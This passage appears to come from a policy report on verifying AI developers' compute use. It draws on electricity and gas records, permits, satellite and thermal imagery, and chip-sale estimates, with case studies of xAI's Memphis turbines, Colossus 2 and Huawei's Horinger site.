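This gap is likely to grow. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas generation dedicated to data centers, more than 90 times the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, though many of these plants may never be built. It also finds between 5.9 and 9.6 GW tied to specific sites in Anthropic's contracts, with about 2.5 GW to come from on-site gas. It quotes a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic bought commitments for 1.7 GW of gas generators for $3.4 billion. Generator sellers therefore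 have records an overseer could use.

The best evidence of on-site generation is a meter on each generator's output, but the operator usually owns that meter, whereas gas bills come from outside the company. To convert gas to electricity, the overseer multiplies the energy in the gas by the generator's efficiency, which is roughly 35% for a simple turbine and 55% or more for a plant that also uses the turbine's waste heat. If a site burned gas containing 300,000 MWh of energy, it produced about 105,000 MWh of electricity at 35% efficiency or 165,000 MWh at 55%. The 60,000 MWh difference could supply 36 million H100-hours, so the overseer needs to know the type of generator, which the air permit normally specifies.

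### The Memphis turbines

In Memphis, Tennessee, the number of generators in the permit application differed greatly from the number on site. In June 2024, the developer xAI (now SpaceXAI) announced a data center there, later named Colossus 1, and soon began installing gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that represents opponents of the project, gives a timeline in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

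In August 2024, SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits for the site, and the department found none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines around the clock. SELC then arranged a flight over the site with SouthWings, a volunteer pilots' group. Photographs from the flight, which SELC released on April 9, 2025, showed 35 turbines.

Days later, Memphis Mayor Paul Young said that only 15 of the turbines were running. SELC arranged a second flight, this time with a thermal camera. The images, dated April 24, showed more than 30 running.

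Some news coverage confused the application with a permit. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* described 15 turbines as already permitted, but the health department didn't approve them until July 2. By then SELC had given notice, on behalf of the civil rights organization NAACP, that it intended to sue, and xAI had removed the turbines not covered by its application. The department also maintained that companies could run temporary turbines without a permit. SELC appealed, and the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December 2025. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated that even temporary turbines need permits.

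Meanwhile, xAI had begun using turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, Colossus 2. Plaintiffs allege that the company installed and operated them between August and December 2025 (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). According to SELC, the first public sign was noise complaints from neighbors in November. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* later documented the turbines with thermal drone footage. In January 2026 xAI applied for a permit to run 41 turbines, and Mississippi's environmental regulator approved it on March 10.

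The NAACP sued in April over 27 turbines that it said xAI had built and run without permits, and in May it asked the court to shut them down. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to have the suit dismissed on constitutional grounds. On October 30, she denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She held that the turbines did not count as "mobile sources" under Mississippi's clean air rules. These rulings let the case continue but do not decide whether xAI broke the law.

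An overseer relying on the county's files would have found no turbines in August 2024 and 15 the following spring, when the site had 35. The thermal images showed how many turbines were running, but only at the time of the flight, and they didn't measure how much electricity each one produced. To estimate chip-hours, an overseer would still have needed the turbines' ratings and either fuel records or output readings.

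### Who may see the readings

Without the developer's authorization, an overseer normally needs a legal order to get readings from a US utility. Companies' published reports are a weak substitute. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major operators, of which only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported data center electricity separately from their other electricity use.

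The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which produces the government's energy statistics, has tried to collect better data. In early 2024, it began an emergency mandatory survey of cryptocurrency mines, which, like data centers, house many power-hungry chips. An industry group and a mining company sued, a federal court in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA dropped it and agreed to destroy the responses. The agency has been more cautious with data centers, launching voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026 in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers (EIA, 2026). In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA said that the pilots would cover on-site generation and PUE, and that it planned a mandatory national survey.

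On November 27, the EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data center with an IT capacity of at least 1 MW, starting in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year and will publish only aggregates. The notice doesn't say whether answering will be mandatory. The survey's confidentiality law limits the answers to statistical uses, so an overseer probably won't see the figures for a particular site.

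A new federal law may produce some more useful totals. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the president signed in early December 2026, requires utilities to separately report the electricity they sell to data centers, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). If a small utility serves only one data center, its total could reveal that site's consumption, unless the EIA withholds the figure.

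Other US rules apply only to very large users. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says federal regulators have approved a registry for PJM, an eastern US grid region, to which utilities must report customers using 50 MW or more. A bill in Congress would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint to the EPA every year (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026)). Under a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, customers seeking a new connection of 75 MW or more must tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in the state and about their backup generators. A cluster that can complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days needs about 34 MW, so on its own it would fall below all three thresholds.

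The EU's threshold is much lower. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report to a European database every year, with an exception for defense and civil protection. They report the site's total energy use and the energy used by its IT equipment, from which an overseer could calculate its average PUE. But the database publishes only national and EU totals, and the authorities must keep each site's figures confidential, so an overseer without access to the database would have to ask the operator for a copy of its submission.

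## Using satellite and thermal images to size a data center and see whether it runs

An overseer who can't get a site's meter readings can still buy satellite images of it. Satellite companies don't need the developer's permission to take them, and the developer can't edit them. Ordinary satellite photographs often show a building's cooling equipment, though not the chips inside. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how many servers the building can hold. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate the IT power of large AI data centers.

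Researchers have disagreed about how useful satellite images are for sizing data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are difficult to determine from images. The study accepts that images cannot show the chips inside a building, but it argues that images are good evidence of construction progress and can support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's later results give a clearer idea of how broad those estimates are.

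### Dating each building

Data centers usually open one building at a time, so the overseer first has to work out when each building could have started running. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with 10-meter pixels, which are detailed enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less show individual cooling units and their fans. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars.

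The start date is still partly a guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a Google site in Nebraska, lists the first building as operational from April 8, 2024, six months after its roof was finished and five months after the equipment around it looked complete. It lists the second building as operational from November 19, 2024, when its cooling towers were just finished, but Epoch AI was not confident that it was operational until April 21, 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the second building holds 48,000 H100e, which could have provided 176 million H100e-hours in the 153 days between those two dates, enough for four training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

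The developer's dates can settle the question if they agree with the images. In the specimen ledger, 10,000 GB200s at Site B went into use on February 15. If an image from early January showed a finished building with its cooling fans turning, the overseer should ask what was running. At 35% utilization, those chips could have performed 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP between January 1 and February 14.

Analysts can also use images to check a company's claims about construction progress. The Federation of American Scientists checked claims about a 100 MW data center that Khazna, a regional company, was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed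 that the foundations weren't finished.

A building site can change a lot in 18 days, so the later images are better evidence. In May and June, workers still seemed to be laying the floor, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but later said the initial phase would be finished in December 2026. Given the progress visible in the images, the 2025 date looked unrealistic and the 2026 date believable.

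### From cooling units to IT power

The next step is to identify the cooling equipment. Three types are common at large AI sites:

- Cooling towers evaporate water to remove heat. They have a few large fans, often several meters across.
- Air-cooled chillers are boxes that contain a refrigeration system, with many small fans on top. Those at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 fans each.
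- Air-cooled condensers and dry coolers blow air over pipes without evaporating water. They can form large arrays of fans beside a building.

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked for relationships between their capacity and features visible from above. For a chiller, the main feature is the number of fans. The size of the fans and the floor area of the unit are also useful. Once the overseer has estimated the capacity of one unit, the rest of the calculation is:

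- Cooling capacity = number of units × capacity per unit
- IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights, power supplies and other equipment besides the servers. The cooling system has to remove this heat too, so its capacity is normally between the IT power and the total facility power. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying the IT power by a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

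One of the buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model uses these measurements to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 W of cooling for every 3 gallons per minute, so the permitted flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

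This is a good test of the first formula but not the second. If the building had just enough cooling for its equipment, a peak PUE of 1.2 would imply at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building. The servers and other building loads together would need less than half of the cooling capacity. Google may have installed spare towers or planned for equipment that uses more power. An overseer who knew the cooling capacity exactly could still overestimate the IT power by a factor of two.

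### From IT power to chips

The last step is to estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power per chip, including the chip's share of the server and other IT equipment. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumes the same overheads as for the GB200 and multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74. If it doesn't know the type of chip, it looks at which chips the owner was buying about one quarter before the building opened.

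That guess can matter far more than the cooling estimate. Epoch AI assigns the same 79 MW of IT power to all five existing and planned buildings in Omaha, but their estimated computing capacity varies tenfold:

| Building | Estimated opening | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
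| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The increase comes from the newer chips that Epoch AI expects Google to install. Google could also put newer chips in the first building without changing anything visible outside. With the chip mix assumed for the third building, the first would gain 71,000 H100e, enough to complete four 10^26 FLOP runs at once in 100 days. The images are therefore mainly useful for checking power, and the chip type has to come from other records.

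### How large the errors are

The capacity of a cooling unit depends on how its operator runs it and on the weather. A chiller removes more heat on a cold day than on a hot one. Based on manufacturers' specifications, Epoch AI says the true capacity could be from half to twice what its model predicts.

Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. However, some errors were larger before Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. The range therefore describes how well the model fits the sites used to adjust it, and errors at a new site may be larger.

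A further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means a one in five chance that the true value lies outside 71 to 140 MW. At 140 MW, the extra 40 MW could supply 27,500 H100s, more than the 16,700 needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. An error of this size could hide a cluster capable of that run at any site estimated at more than about 61 MW of IT power, or 35 MW if the chips are GB200s.

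More sources can narrow the range. Epoch AI compared six estimates of power capacity per building at the Abilene site, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. If 190 MW were correct instead, each building would have about 31 MW more IT power at a PUE of 1.4, and that extra power would still be enough for the H100 cluster.

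The Federation of American Scientists gives an example with a wider range. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, ran from about 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW. The study also used an October 2025 image to compare a newer substation there with a nearby one that the local utility had labeled as 150 MW. The two looked about the same size, so the study inferred that the newer one could also supply about 150 MW. This was consistent with the utility's announced plans to supply another 150 MW, although the older substation was actually delivering 142 MW. The image also showed 12 gas turbines, fewer than the 15 in the permit that followed the dispute over xAI's turbines.

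Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the fans for cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. Epoch AI later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. Checking the estimate against the building's floor area showed that it was unrealistically high, but a smaller mistake of the same kind might produce a believable estimate.

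The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI says a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. About 25,500 Trainium2s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, so one building could be large enough for such a run. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as servers use more power in the same space. For now, an overseer checking an Amazon site will need electricity readings, permits or an inspection.

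### The one-gigawatt claim at Colossus 2

The best-known dispute over a satellite estimate concerns Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis. On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk, who ran the company, posted on X that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said it would reach 1.5 GW in April.

Epoch AI replied on X two days later. It agreed Colossus 2 was running, but said the site probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. It also said the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the estimated cooling capacity at 350 MW.

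Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have answered Epoch AI directly. xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced an answer suggesting that the launch might be happening in phases, but that isn't a company statement.

More useful evidence came when SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, filed to go public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the filing, which says the first cluster has about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power used by the servers, so it adds 14% for other IT equipment and gets 239 MW. It concludes from the images that this cluster came online around October 2025 and was still the only one running in mid-January. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would have needed about 335 MW, a third of what Musk had announced.

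The error in the cooling model hardly mattered because the margin was so large. At the first cluster's power per chip, 550,000 chips would need about 1,200 MW of IT power. Even if Epoch AI had underestimated the cooling by a factor of two, the site would have had only 700 MW.

Musk had said that the cluster was operational, but he may have been describing what the site was designed to become. The glossary of SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, defines "gigawatt-scale" as "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more". A site can meet that definition long before it uses a gigawatt.

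The table shows how the site grew, using the dates and estimates in Epoch AI's account.

| Date | What the images showed | Estimated IT power in use |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW; turbines not fully connected | None yet |
| October 19, 2025 | Turbines apparently connected and batteries in place | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | One array of condensers almost complete, two more under construction | 239 MW |
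| April 6, 2026 | First array finished, second about half finished | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW and generation for about 900 MW | 946 MW |

Different people can count the equipment quite consistently. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers on August 22, 2025, and also estimated 200 MW of cooling. It calculated that this much cooling could support about 110,000 GB200s, the number SpaceX's filing later gave.

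Most of the 946 MW that Epoch AI still gave in its August 2026 update comes from the company, not from satellite measurement. SpaceX's filing describes a second cluster of 220 MW and a further expansion of more than 400 MW. Adding these to the first 210 MW gives 830 MW for the servers, and 14% more for other IT equipment gives 946 MW. An overseer who used this figure to check SpaceX's declaration would therefore largely be comparing the company's figure with itself. The independent estimate from the cooling equipment was about 850 MW, which is reasonably close, but it could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, so it would be consistent with anything from about 610 to 1,190 MW.

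Epoch AI's forecasts for the site were less accurate than its estimate of what was already there. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, and in January Epoch AI changed the date to May. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the estimates in the table correspond to 686 MW of facility power in early April and 1,324 MW in mid-June, so May was a good forecast and February was too early. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed 946 MW of IT power on November 6. A newer Epoch AI list gives 1,246 MW.

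These images don't show whose work the chips were doing. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. According to SpaceX's filing, as quoted by Willison, the company was training its model Grok 5 there in May 2026. A tenth of the site's estimated 1.1 million H100e is enough for six simultaneous 10^26 FLOP runs over 100 days. The overseer would need the rental contracts and usage logs as well as the images to check any of the three companies.

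### Signs of operation at Huawei's Horinger site

The same methods can work in a country where an overseer has less access to permits and company records. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a large site in Inner Mongolia owned by the Chinese chip developer Huawei. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye excluded them and estimated that the four apparently complete buildings elsewhere on the site have 286 MW of IT power capacity.

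They looked for signs of which buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts" around them. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade can appear in a slightly different place in each color.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses signs such as moving fans and parked cars to date when each building started operating. The first building had been structurally complete since February 2025, and moving fans were visible on June 11. Another building still had a crane and no visible vapor in March 2026, but by May 12 its fans were moving and cars were parked outside. The fourth AI building was complete but showed no signs of operation, so Epoch AI expected it to open in December.

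Moving fans are stronger evidence that a data center is running than a finished roof, because they show that part of the cooling system is working. They don't show how much heat it is removing, and an operator may run fans during tests. A lack of visible vapor is weaker evidence that the building is idle, because vapor condenses less readily in warm, dry air. If a developer has declared a building idle, the overseer should look for moving fans in several images before questioning the declaration.

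The 286 MW is the four buildings' capacity, not an estimate of what the servers were using. To estimate use, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks occupied in the surrounding district. This gives about 216 MW for the four buildings and 170 MW for the three running by August 2026. The images can't confirm that the district-wide rate applies to Huawei's buildings.

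Cottier and Bye estimated which chips the buildings held from Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing a four-month lag for deployment. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The 910Cs would be 11% of all those sold by the end of March 2026, which is believable. But they chose the chip type from the same sales estimates, so this share doesn't independently confirm it.

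If the buildings held Nvidia's Blackwell chips instead, the same 170 MW could support about 200,000 H100e, based on the ratio of computing capacity to power at Colossus 2. That is well above the top of the 90% interval, and the buildings could look the same from above. So I trust the power estimate for Horinger more than the computing capacity estimate.

### What a thermal image measures

A thermal camera detects infrared radiation, which every surface gives off. Warmer surfaces give off more, so the overseer can estimate a surface's temperature from its radiation after correcting for the material and the air between the surface and the satellite. A row of chillers that is warmer than its surroundings is probably running. The camera also works at night, when the sun isn't heating the roofs.

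Turning temperature into megawatts is much harder, because most of a data center's heat doesn't leave as radiation. The power radiated by a surface is:

Radiated power = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × area × temperature^4

Power is in watts, area in square meters and temperature in kelvins. Emissivity, from 0 to 1, describes how well the material radiates. At around 27 °C, a surface with an emissivity of 1 radiates about 6 W more per square meter for each extra degree. If a data center warmed its entire 100,000 square meter roof by 1 °C, the roof would radiate an extra 0.6 MW, while the servers inside could be using 100 MW.

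Fans carry away most of the remaining heat in warm air. To remove 100 MW by warming air by 10 °C, they would have to move about 10 metric tons of air every second. The satellite mostly measures heat from the surfaces below this air, not from the air itself, so the overseer would have to know how much air was moving and how much it had warmed. At a cooling tower, much of the heat goes into evaporating water. Removing 100 MW by evaporation alone takes about 40 kg of water per second, and the heat stored in the vapor doesn't warm the tower.

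The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* also reports on an Arizona State University study that measured air temperatures near the ground at data centers around Phoenix. On average, the air downwind of them was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than the air upwind, and the researchers could measure the effect up to about 540 meters away. To calculate the total heat from such readings, they would also need to know the wind speed and the height of the warm air.

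### What different thermal satellites can separate

The American Landsat satellites provide free thermal images in which each pixel covers about 100 by 100 meters, so one pixel may include part of a roof, a row of cooling units and a parking lot. If the cooling units filled a fifth of the pixel and were 10 °C warmer than everything around them, the whole pixel would appear only about 2 °C warmer. A dark roof in the morning sun could have the same effect. Landsat is more useful for detecting that a large site has warmed over several years than for telling which building is running.

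The British company SatVu sells much sharper thermal images. Its satellite HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in June. About 800 HotSat-2 pixels would fit inside one Landsat pixel. At this resolution an overseer should be able to tell one data hall from the next and see which rows of cooling units are warm. But a fan 5.5 meters across would cover only a pixel or two, and the small fans on a chiller would blur together.

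SatVu has also published a thermal image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, taken by its first satellite, HotSat-1. An image like this can show which parts of a site were giving off heat when the satellite passed. It doesn't measure how much electricity those parts were using, and it can't show what happened an hour later.

No published study appears to have measured a data center's electrical load from satellite heat readings and checked the result against a meter. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for further research. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center is operating and what equipment it has, rather than to measure its load. The thermal flights over the Memphis turbines served a similar purpose, since the dispute was about how many turbines were running.

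An overseer with access to a declared site could help fill this gap. It could order thermal images on several nights when the site was using different amounts of power, record the wind and humidity, and compare the images with the utility's meter readings. The comparison would show whether the heat readings follow power use closely enough to be useful, and how large the errors are. The results would apply only to sites with similar cooling equipment, and the overseer would need to test them on a second site before using them at sites where it has no meter readings.

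## Searching for data centers the developer did not list

The checks described so far start from a known address. The overseer has no address for an undeclared data center, so it has to search a region for the building or a market for the equipment, and it can never see all of either.

This makes an unsuccessful search hard to interpret. How far it should reassure the overseer depends on how likely it was to succeed:

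Chance that a site exists after an unsuccessful search = *p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d*)

Here *p* is the overseer's estimate, before the search, of the chance that an undeclared site exists, and *d* is the chance that the search would find such a site if it existed. If *p* is 10%, an unsuccessful search lowers the estimate to about 1% when *d* is 90%, but only to about 5% when *d* is 50%. The value of *d* depends mainly on the size of the site.

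### What the public map covers

Epoch AI has mapped 96 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, estimating many sites' power from their cooling equipment. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that the map covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. In November 2025 the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. That earlier figure was a share of all capacity delivered, including chips not yet running, and would have been closer to 19% as a share of running capacity.

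The other 54% may be missing for reasons other than secrecy. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, mostly in the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also says it misses many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing. If the unmapped capacity uses power about as efficiently as the mapped capacity, it amounts to roughly 18 GW. A cluster of H100s needs 24.3 MW to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, so 18 GW could power more than 700 of them. A data center's absence from the map is therefore no reason for suspicion, and an overseer can't conclude that a company has only two data centers because the map shows only two.

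Ordinary commercial secrecy makes the search harder. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that no public list of planned data centers exists, and that companies often work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for example, used one called Wildcat LLC. An unfamiliar name on a permit is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Epoch AI usually starts from a written source. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and read elsewhere that some were in Madison County. It looked through images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. It also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for a Meta site there, so in both cases it already knew roughly where to look.

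### Finding a site from above

Without such a tip, the overseer has to examine a much larger area. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices for commercial images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one set covering Texas would cost at least $10 million. The overseer could spend less by looking for new roofs and cleared land in the free Sentinel-2 images, then buying sharp images of the likely places. In the sharp images, Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation, because warehouses and factories seldom have all three.

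Researchers disagree about how well satellite images can reveal data centers that a developer did not list. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic to identify. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how well proposed AI treaties could be enforced, concludes that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10,000 H100 equivalents, or 10 MW, as long as nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

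The argument depends on cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel.

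Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1,000 W per H100, compared with Epoch AI's 1,453 W. At the higher figure, 10 MW of IT power supports only 6,900 H100s. Since the cooling equipment depends on heat, the detection limit makes more sense in megawatts than in chips.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from one small study. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

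Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained, so it is hard to judge how much confidence the perfect score justifies. A program that misses a quarter of such sites would still have about a 6% chance of finding all of them if there were 10, but practically no chance if there were 100. They also don't report a false alarm rate. If a program examined 100,000 buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, the overseer would have 1,000 false leads to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit is based on a single analysis and that smaller sites might be detectable with more effort.

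A newer test gives less encouraging results. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) used seven general models for analyzing satellite images to sort sites into ten types of infrastructure. The F1 score combines the share of real data centers a model found with the share of its identifications that were right. A model that found half the data centers, and was wrong in half of its identifications, would score 0.5. With the full training data, the seven models scored between 0.33 and 0.51 on data centers, while a baseline using random features scored 0.29. A program built specifically to find large data centers might do better. But a real search would be harder in one respect, because data centers are so rare among a region's buildings that even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

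### Other buildings with a similar steady load

The overseer could instead ask utilities for every customer that draws at least 10 MW day and night. The list would include AI data centers, except those that generate their own power, but it would also include many other customers. The table gives the numbers Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

| Customers | Number | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers above 10 MW, worldwide | 335 to 1,325 | 2023 estimate with a 70% interval; probably too low |
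| Data centers above 0.1 MW, worldwide | 10,000 to 30,000 | From the same 2023 estimate |
| Cryptocurrency mines, United States | 137 | 10,275 MW in total; up to 500 MW each |
| Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants | No count given | Many run around the clock |
| Large hospital and university campuses | No count given | Steady load from many buildings |

A commercial database described by the Princeton librarian Bordelon lists more than 13,000 data centers of all kinds. Few would contain a large AI cluster, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can show which ones do.

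Suppose a country has 1,000 customers with a steady load above 10 MW, and one of them is an undeclared AI site. A test that detects 95% of AI sites and wrongly flags 5% of other customers would produce about 50 false leads. If the overseer then ran a second, equally accurate test on every flagged customer, only two or three false leads should remain, and the chance that both tests flag the real site would be about 90%.

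Combining satellite images with power records works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two sources as independent, and they are in the sense that different organizations produce them. But a cryptocurrency mine draws steady power and has a lot of cooling equipment, so it could pass both tests for the same reason. Chip purchases or a tenant's name would be a better second test for ruling out a mine.

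### Whether a 10^26 FLOP run needs a detectable site

A cluster of 16,700 H100e can complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. That is above Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10,000 H100e, but a cluster at the limit could still finish the run in 167 days, within the usual two to six months for a large training run.

With newer chips, the cluster draws less power, which brings it closer to the limit in megawatts or below it. The table shows how much IT power different chips need to provide 16,700 H100e. The last two rows use Epoch AI's assumptions for Google's buildings in Omaha.

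| Chips | IT power |
|---|---|
| H100 | 24.3 MW |
| GB200 | 13.8 MW |
| Google's mix for a building opening in June 2026 | 11.9 MW |
| Google's expected mix for July 2028 | 3.3 MW |

If Epoch AI's assumptions for 2028 are right, a cluster that can complete this run in 100 days will need about as much power as the largest site Clymer's program missed. An overseer who relies on satellite searches should therefore recalculate how much computing they can detect whenever a new generation of chips goes into service.

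Much larger sites are easier to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and expects that governments could locate large data centers within days or weeks. A site of that size could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in 17 days.

These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could go undiscovered if they were deliberately hidden. Developers could also spread training over many small sites, although *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that chip tracking, financial audits and whistleblowers together could still expose such a project.

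### The limit from chips without a known owner

Chip sales can also be used to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be, because even a well-hidden cluster needs chips that somebody made and sold. Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have a named owner. Another 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips, which they take as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

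The total matches Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, so these "chips" are probably H100e. A million H100e is enough for about 60 clusters that could each complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. The reduction to a million is also a judgment with no calculation behind it. Without that reduction, 4.48 million H100e remain, enough for nearly 270 such clusters.

A bigger problem with using this limit to check a large company is that Epoch AI allocates most chips to owners by dividing up the sellers' revenue, which doesn't show where the chips are. If Google had an undeclared data center, the chips there would already be among the 15.7 million with a named owner. For a company like Google, the relevant limit is the number of its own chips that aren't at declared sites, in storage, or otherwise accounted for.

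Chips can also be resold. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under US export controls. Sellers' reported stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. The buyers of those chips wouldn't appear in an estimate based on the original sales.

The limit is more useful for judging how much an unknown company could have bought, but it needs regular updating because chip sales are growing quickly.

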